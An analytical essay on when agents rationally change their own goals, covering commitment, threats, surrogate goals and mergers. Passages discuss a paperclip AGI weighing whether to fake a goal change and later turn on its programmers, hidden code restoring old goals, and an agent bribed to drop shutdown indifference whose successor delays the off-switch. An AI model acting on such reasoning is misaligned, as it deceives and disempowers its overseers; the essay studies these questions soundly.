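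In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that human emotions work as commitments. Someone who gets angry may pursue a thief even if the pursuit costs more than the thief took. Someone who feels guilty may keep a bargain they could safely break. These feelings would only be a handicap if nobody could detect them, but they show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. In Frank's model, honest people take over if others can identify them easily and die out if nobody can. If identifying them takes effort, honest people and cheats coexist, because people stop checking when cheats are rare, and cheats then do better.

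Economists have studied the same question with models in which preferences evolve. Players act on their own preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this approach in 1992 and used it to explain how a preference for reciprocity can survive when others know about it. In the deterrence game, for example, attackers who can see which defenders want revenge leave those defenders alone and attack the rest. Vengeful defenders get 0 and the others get −5, so the desire for revenge spreads.

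If attackers can see only what share of defenders is vengeful, the desire for revenge doesn't last. When the share is below 40%, attackers target everyone, and vengeful defenders get −8 while forgiving ones get −5. When it is above 40%, nobody attacks deliberately, so forgiving defenders are as safe as vengeful ones. But each accidental attack leaves a vengeful defender 3 worse off than a forgiving one, so the vengeful share slowly falls until deliberate attacks resume.

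*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, gives more general results for two-player games. If players observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning no other way of playing would give them a higher average payoff. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which neither player could get more by changing only their own action. So in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, mutual cheating is the only stable outcome when preferences are hidden, but it can't be stable when they are observed. Even a slight chance of observing preferences can make unstable some inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are hidden.

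These models describe populations, not agents that deliberately rewrite themselves, but they compare preferences as the current-goal test does, with material payoff in place of U. Both imply that a preference can be worth having even if acting on it leaves the agent worse off, but generally only if others can see the preference.

### When the threat fails

An agent that has made itself vengeful may have to carry out its threat. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a good person who can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The retaliation would harm innocent people and achieve nothing. Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to perform. But a good and rational person can't form the intention, because he knows he would have no reason to act on it. Kavka accepts that such a person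 might have a moral reason to corrupt himself by becoming someone who would retaliate.

Kavka's later toxin puzzle separates the intention from the act even more sharply. A person wins a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon, whether or not they then drink it. An agent that could give itself a strong desire to drink the toxin would win the money and then be ill for a day. By its original goals it would prefer to win the money and not drink, but it can't sincerely intend to drink while planning not to. As with a promise, it must accept the illness to get the money.

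Philosophers disagree about whether the later act is rational. Gauthier argued in 1994 that the farmer has good reason to return his neighbour's help. The farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he can't choose that combination, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course of action he can choose includes keeping his word.

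Threats are different on this view. According to MacIntosh (2022), one of Gauthier's principles is that a person shouldn't carry out an intention if he expects to end up worse off than if he had never formed it. The farmer who keeps his word gets 6 instead of the 0 he would have had without the assurance. But a defender who punishes after deterrence fails gets −8 instead of the −5 it would have had if it had never intended to punish. By this principle it shouldn't punish, so it can't rationally form the intention to.

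Others deny that whether it is rational to have a disposition has any bearing on whether it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) holds that someone could benefit from having a disposition, and rationally cause himself to have it, but be irrational to act on it. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis considers the two questions separately and objects to Gauthier's earlier argument that retaliating is rational because intending to retaliate is.

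MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that problems arise when an agent changes its disposition but not its preferences. Before a partner decides whether to cooperate, the agent benefits from being disposed to cooperate, but once the partner has cooperated, it benefits from being disposed to cheat. A rational agent would therefore drop the disposition to cooperate, and a partner who foresees this won't trust the agent. If the agent makes the disposition impossible to drop, MacIntosh thinks the disposition merely forces it to cooperate and gives it no reason to.

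MacIntosh proposes that the agent change its preferences instead, so that it prefers to cooperate with agents who have the right kind of preferences. It can then cooperate by maximizing in the usual way. It won't want its old preferences back after its partner has acted, because it now prefers cooperating to cheating. He adds that a set of preferences P is rational to have only if having a different set wouldn't advance P better, which is essentially the current-goal test.

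This makes a change of goal a better commitment than a mere intention. A defender with the revenge term doesn't need an argument that punishing is rational, because punishing is now what it wants most. Punishing is still a pure loss by U, but the defender counted that loss when it compared −8r with −5 before accepting the term.

### Acting as if the goal had changed

An agent might get the same benefits by acting as if it had the new goal, as Bostrom suggests in his footnote about the evidential agent that helps similar agents elsewhere. Nobody inspects that agent's goal, so the goal has an effect only through the agent's choices. But the agent has this reason to help only while helping is evidence about something it doesn't know. If it first learns that the others have already helped, its choice may no longer be evidence about them, and it may stop helping.

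The defender faces this problem after an attack. If it still maximizes U and considers only what its action can now cause, punishing the attacker lowers U by 3 and brings no benefit. So it can't act as if it wanted revenge at the one moment when this would matter, and an attacker who understands how it chooses will know this.

A different decision theory could remove the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others may already have predicted. A defender using this theory would choose the procedure that does best when attackers can predict it. A procedure that punishes leads to an attack with probability r and scores −8r, while one that doesn't punish scores −5, the same numbers as for the revenge term. If r is small, the defender will punish any attack without having changed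 U.

This is a serious objection. In the notation used earlier, E[U | π', U'] is no greater than E[U | π', U], because the agent can carry out π' while keeping U, and attackers respond to π' either way. Miller and colleagues say the choice of decision theory probably matters in cases such as blackmail, but they don't pursue the question.

The objection has limits. An agent that doesn't already reason this way would have to rewrite its decision procedure to get the benefit, and attackers would have to verify the new procedure. That might be harder than verifying a revenge term, since they would need to work out how the procedure handles an attacker who is trying to predict it. The procedure also doesn't help if others respond to the goal itself, as the villain with the scanner does. But one decision procedure could cover every promise and threat, while an agent that changes its goals might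 need a separate term for each.

Agents can also cooperate without changing their goals if they act through programs that can read each other. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studies games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting a different one. This simple version is fragile because a copy with one extra blank line counts as a different program.

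The players also can't replace their programs after submitting them. A running agent that can edit its own code can't offer that guarantee unless it hands the decision to a separate program that it can't control. For example, the defender could build a machine that detects attacks and retaliates automatically. The defender would then have a credible threat and could keep U for everything else.

### When a change of goal is the best commitment

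The first condition for a real exception is that others can observe the agent's goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could show others its code, or that a community of agents could agree to let a trusted program examine their code and report only their utility functions. An agent might also rewrite its code to make its goals easier to read. Even if nobody inspected its code, an agent's actions would reveal something about its values, since it would have to act against its own interests to mislead observers. But behaviour is weaker evidence about an agent that can change its goals at any time, because its past actions may reflect a goal it no longer has.

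The change must also be hard to reverse. Judged by U, the agent would do best to convince others that its goal has changed while keeping the old one. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent might really change its goal but first hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old one. The virus would have to work against the changed agent's will, because that agent wouldn't want its old goal back. Both the changed agent and others would therefore search for such a virus.

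The temptation to cheat in this way is greater for promises than for threats. Suppose the defender has the revenge term and r is 0.1. A hidden switch that removed the term after an attack would raise the defender's expected result from −0.8 to −0.5. But if the attacker found the switch in advance, it would attack and the defender would get −5. The switch is therefore worth hiding only if the chance of discovery is below about 7%. For the farmer, a hidden switch would raise the result from 6 to 10, and discovery would reduce it to 0, so he would hide one if the chance of discovery were below 40%. A partner relying on a promise should therefore inspect the code more carefully than an enemy deciding whether to believe a threat.

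Finally, the agent must have no easier way to commit itself. Schelling describes many alternatives. A person can stake his reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to someone who will be paid for carrying out the threat. Two people who don't trust each other to donate a million dollars to the Red Cross can each give a little at a time and stop if the other does. Changing a goal is also risky, because the new goal applies to everything its wording covers. A goal of taking revenge needs a definition of an attack, and a goal of never giving in to blackmail needs a definition of blackmail. Miller and colleagues ask how an agent would distinguish a blackmailer from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

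Reputation is usually the easiest of these alternatives to use, but it may work less well for agents that can change their goals. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent that broke a promise could win back trust by visibly modifying itself, so it would have less to lose by breaking its word. Others would then rely less on its wish to protect its reputation. Refusing to change could also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world in which anyone can cast a spell that forces the caster to tell the truth, and everyone recognizes the spell. Someone who declined to cast it before a trial or a business negotiation would seem less trustworthy than if the spell had never existed.

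## Changing goals under threat, for payment or by agreement

Sometimes others want an agent to have a different goal and can reward it for changing or punish it for refusing. Bostrom writes only two sentences about these "social preferences", so most of the examples come from other writers.

### Payment, defeat and rehabilitation

Omohundro wrote in 2013 that a system may change its goals if it becomes convinced that refusing would very probably lead to an outcome that is terrible by its current goals, such as being shut down.

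A system with very little money might accept a marketer's payment in return for wanting to promote his products. Suppose a paperclip maker can afford wire for only 100 paperclips. The marketer will buy it wire for 400 more if it adopts a goal that takes up half its working time. It could make 500 paperclips working full time, so at half time it makes 250 instead of 100, and the change passes the current-goal test. But it would do better to keep its original goal, U, and advertise the products as a paid job, because it could then leave if it got a better offer. The marketer needs to change the agent's goal only if he can't supervise the work or wants the agent to continue after he stops paying.

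A defeated system will prefer altered goals to destruction, provided the alteration preserves some of its original goals. If the victor wants staples and no paperclips at all, U scores surrender and destruction both at 0, and the loser has no reason to cooperate. So a victor who needs the loser to stop fighting or open up its code has to preserve some of the loser's goals. This isn't necessary if the victor can rewrite the loser by force, but in that case the loser hasn't chosen the change.

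A criminal system might add law-abiding terms to its utility function to stay out of prison. This may be the smallest sacrifice of the three changes. If the system could make 100 paperclips a year with stolen wire, 80 with bought wire and none in prison, a strong aversion to theft would reduce its output by 20 paperclips a year without weakening its desire for paperclips. An agent that has to satisfy a court should look for the change that loses the least by U, so it would offer an aversion to theft before offering to care about its victims.

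### The paperclip maker's bargain with its programmers

Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about an AGI that cares only about paperclips and makes itself more intelligent to produce more. When it reaches roughly human level, its programmers notice and worry that it may one day turn them into paperclips. But they would win fame and fortune as the first owners of such a machine, so they ask what it can do to calm their fears. They would have no reason to believe a promise to look after them, so the AGI rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires.

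Suppose an AGI that keeps its goal U has a 30% chance of surviving to make 100 paperclips, and that giving up part of U raises the chance to 90%.

| Weight on paperclips | Chance of surviving | Paperclips if it survives | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (keep U) | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| Half | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
| One third | 0.9 | 33.3 | 30 |

The AGI should accept any share above one third, which is 0.3 divided by 0.9. If the programmers knew these numbers, they could therefore demand almost two thirds of its utility function. If the AGI had a 60% chance of surviving unchanged, it would insist on keeping more than two thirds.

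The table is based on the assumption that half the weight leads to half the paperclips. Whether it does depends on how the AGI combines the two goals. If it adds up points, it may put everything into whichever goal yields more points per unit of resources, as in the earlier example of paperclips and thumbtacks. Multiplying works better. If the AGI maximizes the square root of (resources for paperclips × resources for people) and has 100 units of resources, an even split scores 50 and a 60–40 split scores about 49, so it will divide them evenly.

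The AGI in the story also considers pretending to change its goals, then turning on the programmers once it is strong enough. With the same numbers, an undetected pretence would give it a 90% chance of making 100 paperclips. If the programmers catch it pretending with probability d, and switch it off when they do, it can expect to make 90 × (1 − d) paperclips. This is more than 45 only if d is below 50%. Miller and colleagues have their AGI decide that it would probably do worse by cheating.

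When it eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. A person who obeys a threat usually stops when the danger has passed, but an agent that has changed its goal has no wish to change back. Likewise, the agent threatened by the villain with a gun and a scanner will keep pursuing the goal he demanded after he has gone.

### Merging with a rival

Two agents can also change their goals by agreement. Suppose a paperclip maker and an equally strong thumbtack maker are competing for 100 units of metal. A fight would waste 20 units and the winner would take the other 80, so each expects 40. If both adopt a shared utility function that devotes half the metal to each product, each agent's original goal gets 50 units. Any split that gives each product between 40 and 60 units would be acceptable to both. If the paperclip maker had a 70% chance of winning,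 it would expect 56 units from a fight and its rival would expect 24, so the paperclip maker would accept no less than 56.

They could instead keep their goals and sign a treaty that gave each of them 50 units. But each would then have a reason to cheat, and would have to use metal to guard against the other. Once they share a goal, neither gains by taking the other's metal, because both would use it the same way.

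Miller and colleagues point out that mergers tend to conserve preferences. The paperclip maker gives up half the weight it places on paperclips only because its partner takes on the same amount. Someone who studied only one agent would conclude that goal protection had failed badly, even though the pair cares as much about paperclips as before.

The agents may not agree on what would happen without a merger. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 64 units from a fight, and no division of 100 units gives both 64. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the game of Chicken to illustrate this problem. In Chicken, two players each want the other to swerve. If both expect the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who does. A player who doesn't expect to win also has a reason to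 claim that it does.

### Making a clash harmless

Rivals may be able to avoid the harm of conflict without agreeing on who would win. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert. A country can send soldiers or only its leader, and soldiers are the better choice whatever the other country does. Both may send soldiers to demand the desert, which would mean war.

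The countries can instead tell their representatives to send only leaders, but to dislike a clash between leaders as much as a war.

| What happens | Payoffs with soldiers | Leaders only, as the representatives score it | Leaders only, as the countries score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
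| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if they clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before. The countries can see that they won't be worse off without knowing how likely a clash is. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16 and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

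The argument relies on the representatives playing two games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible for an agent that acts on its utility function, but less so for a person who knows that the "war" isn't real. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send soldiers against an unarmed neighbour.

Some versions let everyone keep their goals. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players act through programs that "renegotiate" when their demands clash, replacing the result with one that is better for both. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, suggests that two AIs could simulate a war and accept the result. Agents that can bind themselves to such a procedure do not need to rewrite U.

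### Surrogate goals

An agent can also use this idea to protect itself from threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the method in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who cares about money and even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore adds a term to her utility function that makes her care intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, she is still alive.

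Suppose that paying lowers Alice's utility by 10 and dying lowers it by 100, and that she refuses one threat in five, which Bob then carries out. Her expected loss from each threat against her life is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. Her expected loss from a threat to make the sphere is only 0.8 × 10 = 8 by her original utility function U, but it is still 28 by her new function U + V, so she keeps taking Bob seriously. If she only acted as though she hated the sphere, she would have no reason to pay when he threatened to make it. Bob could work this out, and he would go back to threatening her life. Baumann notes that an agent whose decision theory lets it follow the best overall policy could respond correctly to sphere threats without altering U, much like the defender that used functional decision theory.

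The surrogate goal should concern something so rare that it never distracts Alice from her other goals, or she could care only about spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat. Preventing murder would be a bad surrogate, because Bob could then threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. If making a sphere is harder than carrying out a death threat, Bob will still threaten to kill her. According to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, one of the two main obstacles is that usually neither side knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the threatener.

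Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar method, objects that the new goal won't be stable. Alice now hates the sphere, so she has the same reason to deflect threats from it, perhaps towards a gold cube. Baumann suggests that she could also value keeping her new utility function for its own sake, though he isn't sure how to build this in. Switching from spheres to cubes does no harm according to U, since Alice originally cared about neither. Switching becomes dangerous if she does it so often that Bob stops believing she cares about any of these objects.

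Alice could go further and choose a surrogate that she originally *wanted*. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker that expects to meet hostile agents, so it makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone see this. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which advances its original goal. This goal change frustrates other agents' preferences, a possibility that Bostrom mentioned without giving an example. But it works only on enemies who don't question why the agent came to hate green paperclips.

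*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could treat the burning of money as a surrogate goal. It used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The aim was for the model to give in to both threats equally often.

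Explaining the surrogate goal to the models worked poorly. Further training of one model worked well, and so did a procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and then responds to the translation in a fresh context. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, the procedure shifted the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained model. The answering step receives only the translated threat, so the system behaves as if it had the new goal although nobody has changed its goals. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and no threatener in them chose what to threaten. They therefore show that a system can respond in the right way, but not that real threats would shift to the surrogate.

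Strict goal protection could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI would have no way to get permission. The group proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, but the developers would have to define a surrogate goal narrowly enough to exclude any other change.

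### Whether giving in invites more threats

An agent that will change its goals under threat gives others a reason to threaten it. The AGI in the story by Miller and colleagues realizes that someone could force it to change its goals by threatening to kill many people or destroy many paperclips. It therefore gives itself an enormous penalty for ever giving in to blackmail, and makes sure potential blackmailers know about it.

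Suppose an agent will make 100 paperclips if nobody threatens it, 40 if it accepts a blackmailer's goal, and none if it refuses and he carries out his threat. If blackmailers know that it gives in, one will always threaten it, and it will make 40. If they know that it never gives in, most will leave it alone, but with probability f someone will threaten it anyway and carry out the threat. It then expects to make 100 × (1 − f) paperclips, so an aversion to giving in is worth having if f is below 60%.

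The same aversion could have ruined the AGI's bargain with its programmers. They were considering the off switch because they were afraid, and an AGI that never gave in would have frightened them just as much. In Schelling's terms, they were giving a warning, not making a threat. Refusing to compromise would have reduced the AGI's expected number of paperclips from 45 to 30. An aversion to yielding therefore helps only against people who would leave the agent alone if they expected to gain nothing. It is hard to write a rule that identifies these people, especially since they will try to pass off their threats as warnings.

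Baumann worries that threateners might punish an agent for adopting a policy of never giving in. The policy makes threats less profitable, so they would want to discourage others from adopting it, and the punishment would harm what the agent originally cared about. A well-chosen surrogate goal leaves threats as profitable as before, so threateners have no reason to object to it. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for a tougher policy later is also directed at the surrogate.

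Surrogate goals could still attract more threats if threats then took less effort or fewer resources to make. In the example with Alice, she loses 8 instead of 28 to each threat, so she is better off unless threats become more than 3.5 times as common. Agents might also bargain harder once they know that a clash will be harmless. For example, two AIs might each demand 60% of something instead of 50%. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One remedy is for each AI to take part only if the other would have made the same demands had the first refused. Each must then verify what the other would have done, which is harder than reading its present goal.

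A threat can also work because the threatened loss is huge, even if it is very unlikely. Suppose a stranger claims to control the universe and says he will destroy 10²⁰ paperclips unless the agent gives him a little wire. Even if the agent thinks there is only one chance in 10¹² that he can do it, the expected loss is 100 million paperclips, so it should hand over the wire. Yudkowsky and Bostrom call this "Pascal's mugging". Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might protect itself by publicly ceasing to care about unlikely disasters that people use as threats. Measured by U, the agent loses almost nothing by this change if such threats are nearly always empty.

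### A series of small changes

An agent can also lose its goal through a series of changes that each looked acceptable at the time. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million. But he might accept $1 million to take a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to murder, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Alexander supposes that Gandhi would be willing to take five of these pills and then stop. But after five pills he is only 95% as reluctant as he was originally, and he is comfortable with going down to 90%. Once at 90%, he is comfortable with 85%, and so on until he is killing people.

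Suppose, for example, that at any stage Gandhi values taking *n* more pills at n − n²/10, where n is the good the money will do and n²/10 is the harm he expects from having weaker principles. This value is highest at n = 5, where it is 2.5. The original Gandhi values taking ten pills at 0 and all hundred at −900. But after every five pills, the new Gandhi counts n from zero again, so he values the next five at 2.5.

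| What Gandhi does | Pills he takes | Value by his original goals |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee that his later selves will want more | 100 | −900 |
| Foresees it but can't bind them | 0 | 0 |
| Foresees it and binds them to stop at five | 5 | 2.5 |

The current-goal test also counts the decisions Gandhi's future selves will make, so a series of choices that ends with him taking 100 pills fails it. If he can't control those decisions, he should refuse even a pill that would be almost harmless by itself.

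Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a line that Gandhi commits in advance not to cross. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, Gandhi would prefer a fence at 90%, so the commitment has to bind him even when he wants to change it.

Gandhi can only set a fence like this if he knows what the next offer will be. The allied paperclip and thumbtack makers in the earlier example didn't foresee the third agent's demand. Miller and colleagues propose a penalty for any change that is worse as judged by an old goal, which would cover unforeseen offers too. If an agent adds such a penalty whenever it changes its goal, each change has to meet one more standard than the last, so the agent becomes increasingly hard to change.

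## When storing or holding a goal is costly

An agent may do better without part of its goal because storing that part takes memory and consulting it takes time. In people, having a goal can also interfere with the activity that would achieve it. These problems arise even if nobody else can see the goal or cares what it is.

### Comparing the cost with the stakes

Omohundro suggests that an agent may delete bulky parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use. Bostrom weighs the resources needed to store or process such a part against the chance that it will ever make a difference.

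This comparison leaves out how much difference the part would make. It also sets an amount of utility against a probability, so the answer depends on the units. If the agent counted paperclips in thousands, the cost would become a thousand times smaller while the chance stayed the same. The current-goal test avoids both problems because it measures everything by U. The agent should delete a part only if

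c > p × L

Here c is what the agent saves by deleting the part, p is the probability that the part would have changed the agent's actions, and L is how much the agent would lose in that case by acting without it.

Suppose the paperclip maker's U contains a long clause that describes a rare, crumbly alloy and gives no points for clips made of it. Storing the clause for a year reduces output by 0.02 paperclips, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that a shipment of the alloy will arrive. If it arrives after the program has deleted the clause, the program will spend the whole year making clips that are worthless under U.

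| Factory | Loss if the alloy arrives (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cost of the clause (c) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | Delete |
| Large | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Keep |

Bostrom's comparison gives the same result for both factories, because the cost and the chance are the same. The decision changes when the loss passes 20,000 paperclips.

Even the small factory gains only 0.019 paperclips from the deletion, and editing a utility function is risky. If the chance of a mistake that ruins the whole function and loses the year's 1,000 paperclips is more than about one in 53,000, the program should keep the clause. The program also needs a good estimate of p. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that p is really one in a thousand, the expected loss from deleting the clause rises to 0.021 paperclips, and it should keep the clause.

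Bostrom mentions a similar saving in the sea squirt, which gives up part of its brain rather than a goal. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests that part of its brain. It can do without it because it has much less to work out once it has stopped moving.

### Deleting a goal or only rewriting it

An agent can often save space without changing its goal. Suppose the programmers wrote U as a million-row table that gives one point for one paperclip, two points for two, and so on. The agent could replace the table with an instruction to count the paperclips. Every outcome in the table would keep its score, so this would only compress the goal. Deleting the alloy clause would change the goal, because clips that used to score nothing would then score one point each.

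In simulations from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent runs a car factory. Until someone presses a button, it gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. It can make ten of either at a time, so it makes petrol cars. The agent is indifferent to changing the value of an electric car to 0.5 or 1.5, because it would still make petrol cars. It refuses to change the value to 2 or more. The paper calls a new reward function "materially different" if it leads to actions that no longer maximize the value of the original.

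A rewrite can be harmless in the situations the agent expects but harmful in others. Suppose the factory can later make 15 electric cars in the time it takes to make ten petrol ones. The petrol cars are worth 20 points. The electric cars are worth 15 points under the original function but 22.5 under the rewritten one, which values them at 1.5 each. An agent that had accepted the rewrite would therefore make electric cars, even though petrol cars score higher under its original function. Similarly, deleting a clause doesn't affect what the agent does until the situation it covers comes up.

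Rounding is an intermediate option between compressing a goal and deleting it. In the model by Tětek and colleagues, a slightly inaccurate utility function causes only a limited loss, so an agent should store rougher numbers if the savings exceed that loss.

The paperclip maker could also move the alloy clause to an archive that takes few resources to maintain, and keep only a short note to consult the archive before using any metal but steel. Its goal would be the same, but part of it would be stored elsewhere. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) describes a more extreme arrangement, in which an agent can neither inspect nor modify part of its own utility function. That part is a black box in the agent's model of the world, but it still counts towards the agent's utility. So an agent can have a goal without having a copy it can read. An archive is risky because anyone who can edit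 it can edit the goal.

An agent may also keep backup copies of its goal, as Omohundro expects, but each copy uses resources, so the agent must decide how many to keep of each part. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should divide its resources so that a little more would add the same expected utility wherever it went. Suppose each copy reduces the large factory's output by 0.02 paperclips and has an independent 10% chance of becoming corrupted. One backup copy of the alloy clause is worth keeping because it reduces the expected loss from 0.1 paperclips to 0.01. A second would reduce it only from 0.01 to 0.001, which is less than the 0.02 paperclips lost by keeping the copy. If a copy of the instruction to count paperclips reduces output by the same amount, and the factory would make nothing without that instruction, the factory should keep seven backup copies of it.

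The program may even be able to work out the clause again. Perhaps the programmers excluded the alloy because clips made of it can't hold paper, and another part of U already requires paperclips to hold paper. The clause then only records a conclusion, so the program can delete it and test the alloy if a shipment arrives. If the test would mean making 5 fewer paperclips, the expected loss is 0.000005, far below 0.02.

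Storage therefore gives an agent a reason to change its goal only if part of the goal is bulky, the agent couldn't reconstruct that part, and keeping it elsewhere would take too many resources or be too dangerous. This supports Omohundro's view that the case is unlikely. Processing the goal could use more resources than storing it, because the agent consults its utility function, U, whenever it compares plans. But the agent can avoid most of this processing by consulting the alloy clause only when a plan involves an unusual metal.

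### When others learn what the agent has deleted

The calculation so far treats p as fixed, but other people may bring about the situation that the agent has stopped caring about. Suppose a scrap dealer has a warehouse full of the crumbly alloy. He can't sell it to the paperclip maker while U contains the clause. If the program deletes the clause and he finds out, he will offer the program the alloy as cheap wire.

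The program must therefore use the probability that the alloy will arrive *if it deletes the clause*. For the small factory, deletion stops being worthwhile once this probability exceeds one in 50,000. The dealer can send a small sample and see whether the program uses it, so he doesn't need to read the program's code.

Omohundro expects a self-improving system to repair weaknesses that others could exploit, but the program won't repair this one. The purchase is a disaster only under U, the goal it no longer has. Under its new goal, alloy clips are worth as much as any others and the metal was cheap, so the program has no reason to change anything.

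Deletion can also make a bad situation less likely. A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening to contaminate the program's wire if the program doesn't care about contamination. So before deleting anything, the agent has to consider who might learn of it and what they want.

Others can also change c by bribing the agent to drop part of its goal. In the simulated car factory, a "Bribal Cat" offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes the term that makes it indifferent to when someone presses the button. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the button press. If the agent loses 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006.

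A heavier penalty would make the agent harder to bribe, but *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* warns that the agent might then spend a lot of its resources protecting its reward function from remote hazards such as giant meteorites. An attacker could also extort two cars from it by threatening to alter the function, even if the threat was not very credible.

### Goals that get in their own way

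For people, the main cost of holding a goal may be its effect on how they think and feel. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick described the paradox of hedonism, in which people who aim too single-mindedly at pleasure get less of it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly retell his example of a game in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*. People may play football to see their friends or get some exercise, but once the match begins they want to win. A player who kept checking whether he was enjoying himself would probably enjoy the match less.

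In the notation used earlier, E[U | π, U'] can be greater than E[U | π, U] here. For example, two players may run and kick in exactly the same way, but the one who wants to win has more fun.

The economists Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, give a related reason why evolution made people care about many things, rather than only about how many offspring they have. They argue that useful information comes from two sources: a long evolutionary history has established that food is advantageous, while individuals know where the food is. Someone who simply wants food can use both, without working out how each meal will affect how many descendants they have. Similarly, *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) suggests that moths fly towards light because they can't assess the benefits of meeting other moths there.

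But moths didn't choose to want light instead of offspring, so they haven't changed their goals. Their case resembles that of an agent choosing goals for a successor that understands less than it does. Such an agent might do better to give the successor a simple goal than to pass on its own goals.

### Kate and the tennis player

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well. One of his examples is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She believes the best life for her is the happiest one. Because she cares so much about her books, she finds writing rewarding, but she often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If she cared much less, she wouldn't overwork, but writing would bore her and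 she would be even less happy.

Parfit considers the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. By this theory, Kate acts irrationally when she overworks, but it would also be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that makes her do it.

Suppose Kate once cared only about her own happiness and could choose her desires. Her happiness would be 7 if she wanted above all to write good books, and 4 if she didn't. It would be 9 if she had the desire and always stopped work before she was exhausted, but she couldn't manage that. By the current-goal test, she should give herself the desire and accept the exhaustion, much as the defender in the deterrence game accepts the risk of having to take revenge. Unlike the revenge term, Kate's desire would be worth having even if nobody else knew about it.

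This might not change her final goal. Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning prevents him from playing his best. On a professional's advice, he learns to become absorbed in the game and care about it for its own sake. He plays better, and he would have abandoned the new approach if he hadn't.

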